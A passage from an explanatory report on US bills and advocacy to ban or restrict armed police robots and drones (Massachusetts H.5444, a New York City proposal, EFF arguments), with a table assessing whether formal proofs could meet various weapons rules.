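American legislators have mostly proposed bans. Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* describes a state bill, H.5444, that would prohibit making, selling or using robots equipped with weapons, as well as using robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain people. Offenders would face criminal penalties, and people they harmed could sue. The bill was before the legislature in the session that ended in July 2026.

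This bill covers private companies as well as public agencies, so it applies more widely than the Policing Project's moratorium. But it has exceptions for defence contractors and the National Guard, and it would let police use robots in some emergencies involving an imminent threat. Depending on how courts read the emergency exception, it might allow police to use a robot as they did in Dallas. Police would need a warrant where the constitution requires one, and would have to report periodically on their use of robots.

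A narrower New York City proposal would ban the city's police from using or threatening to use an armed robot, and from using any robot in a way likely to cause physical injury, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. The second ban would also cover an unarmed robot that knocks someone over. The bill does not apply to drones.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation wants laws without that gap. Its *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026) argued that cities should not buy weaponised drones or robots at all, and that legislators should restrict multi-purpose machines from causing harm. That restriction would cover conversions like the one in Dallas. In November, soon after the Geneva conference, Guariglia again called for legislation, arguing that armed robots are a domestic problem as well as an international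 one.

### Where a proof would count

| Rule or proposal | What someone must show | Would a proof satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva draft: effects | The user can anticipate and limit them | In part; it can bound the output but not the injury |
| Geneva draft: mission parameters | The system cannot significantly change them by itself | Largely, if engineers also control learning |
| Geneva draft: modifications | A significant change still complies with the laws of war | As evidence only; the state makes the legal judgment |
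| Directive 3000.09, force against people | Verification, realistic tests, legal and senior review, room for human judgment | Only part of the verification |
| Human rights law | Each use was necessary and proportionate | No |
| ICRC proposal | The weapon is not triggered by people | Only for a weapon that never targets people |
| Massachusetts and New York bills | The robot is unarmed, or an exception applies | No |

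A theorem could come closest to satisfying the measure on mission parameters, but the December draft says only that states "should" take that measure, and the draft is not binding. The duty to use force only when necessary already binds police in most countries, but compliance with it is harder to prove because it depends on facts about one person at one moment that no engineer can know in advance.
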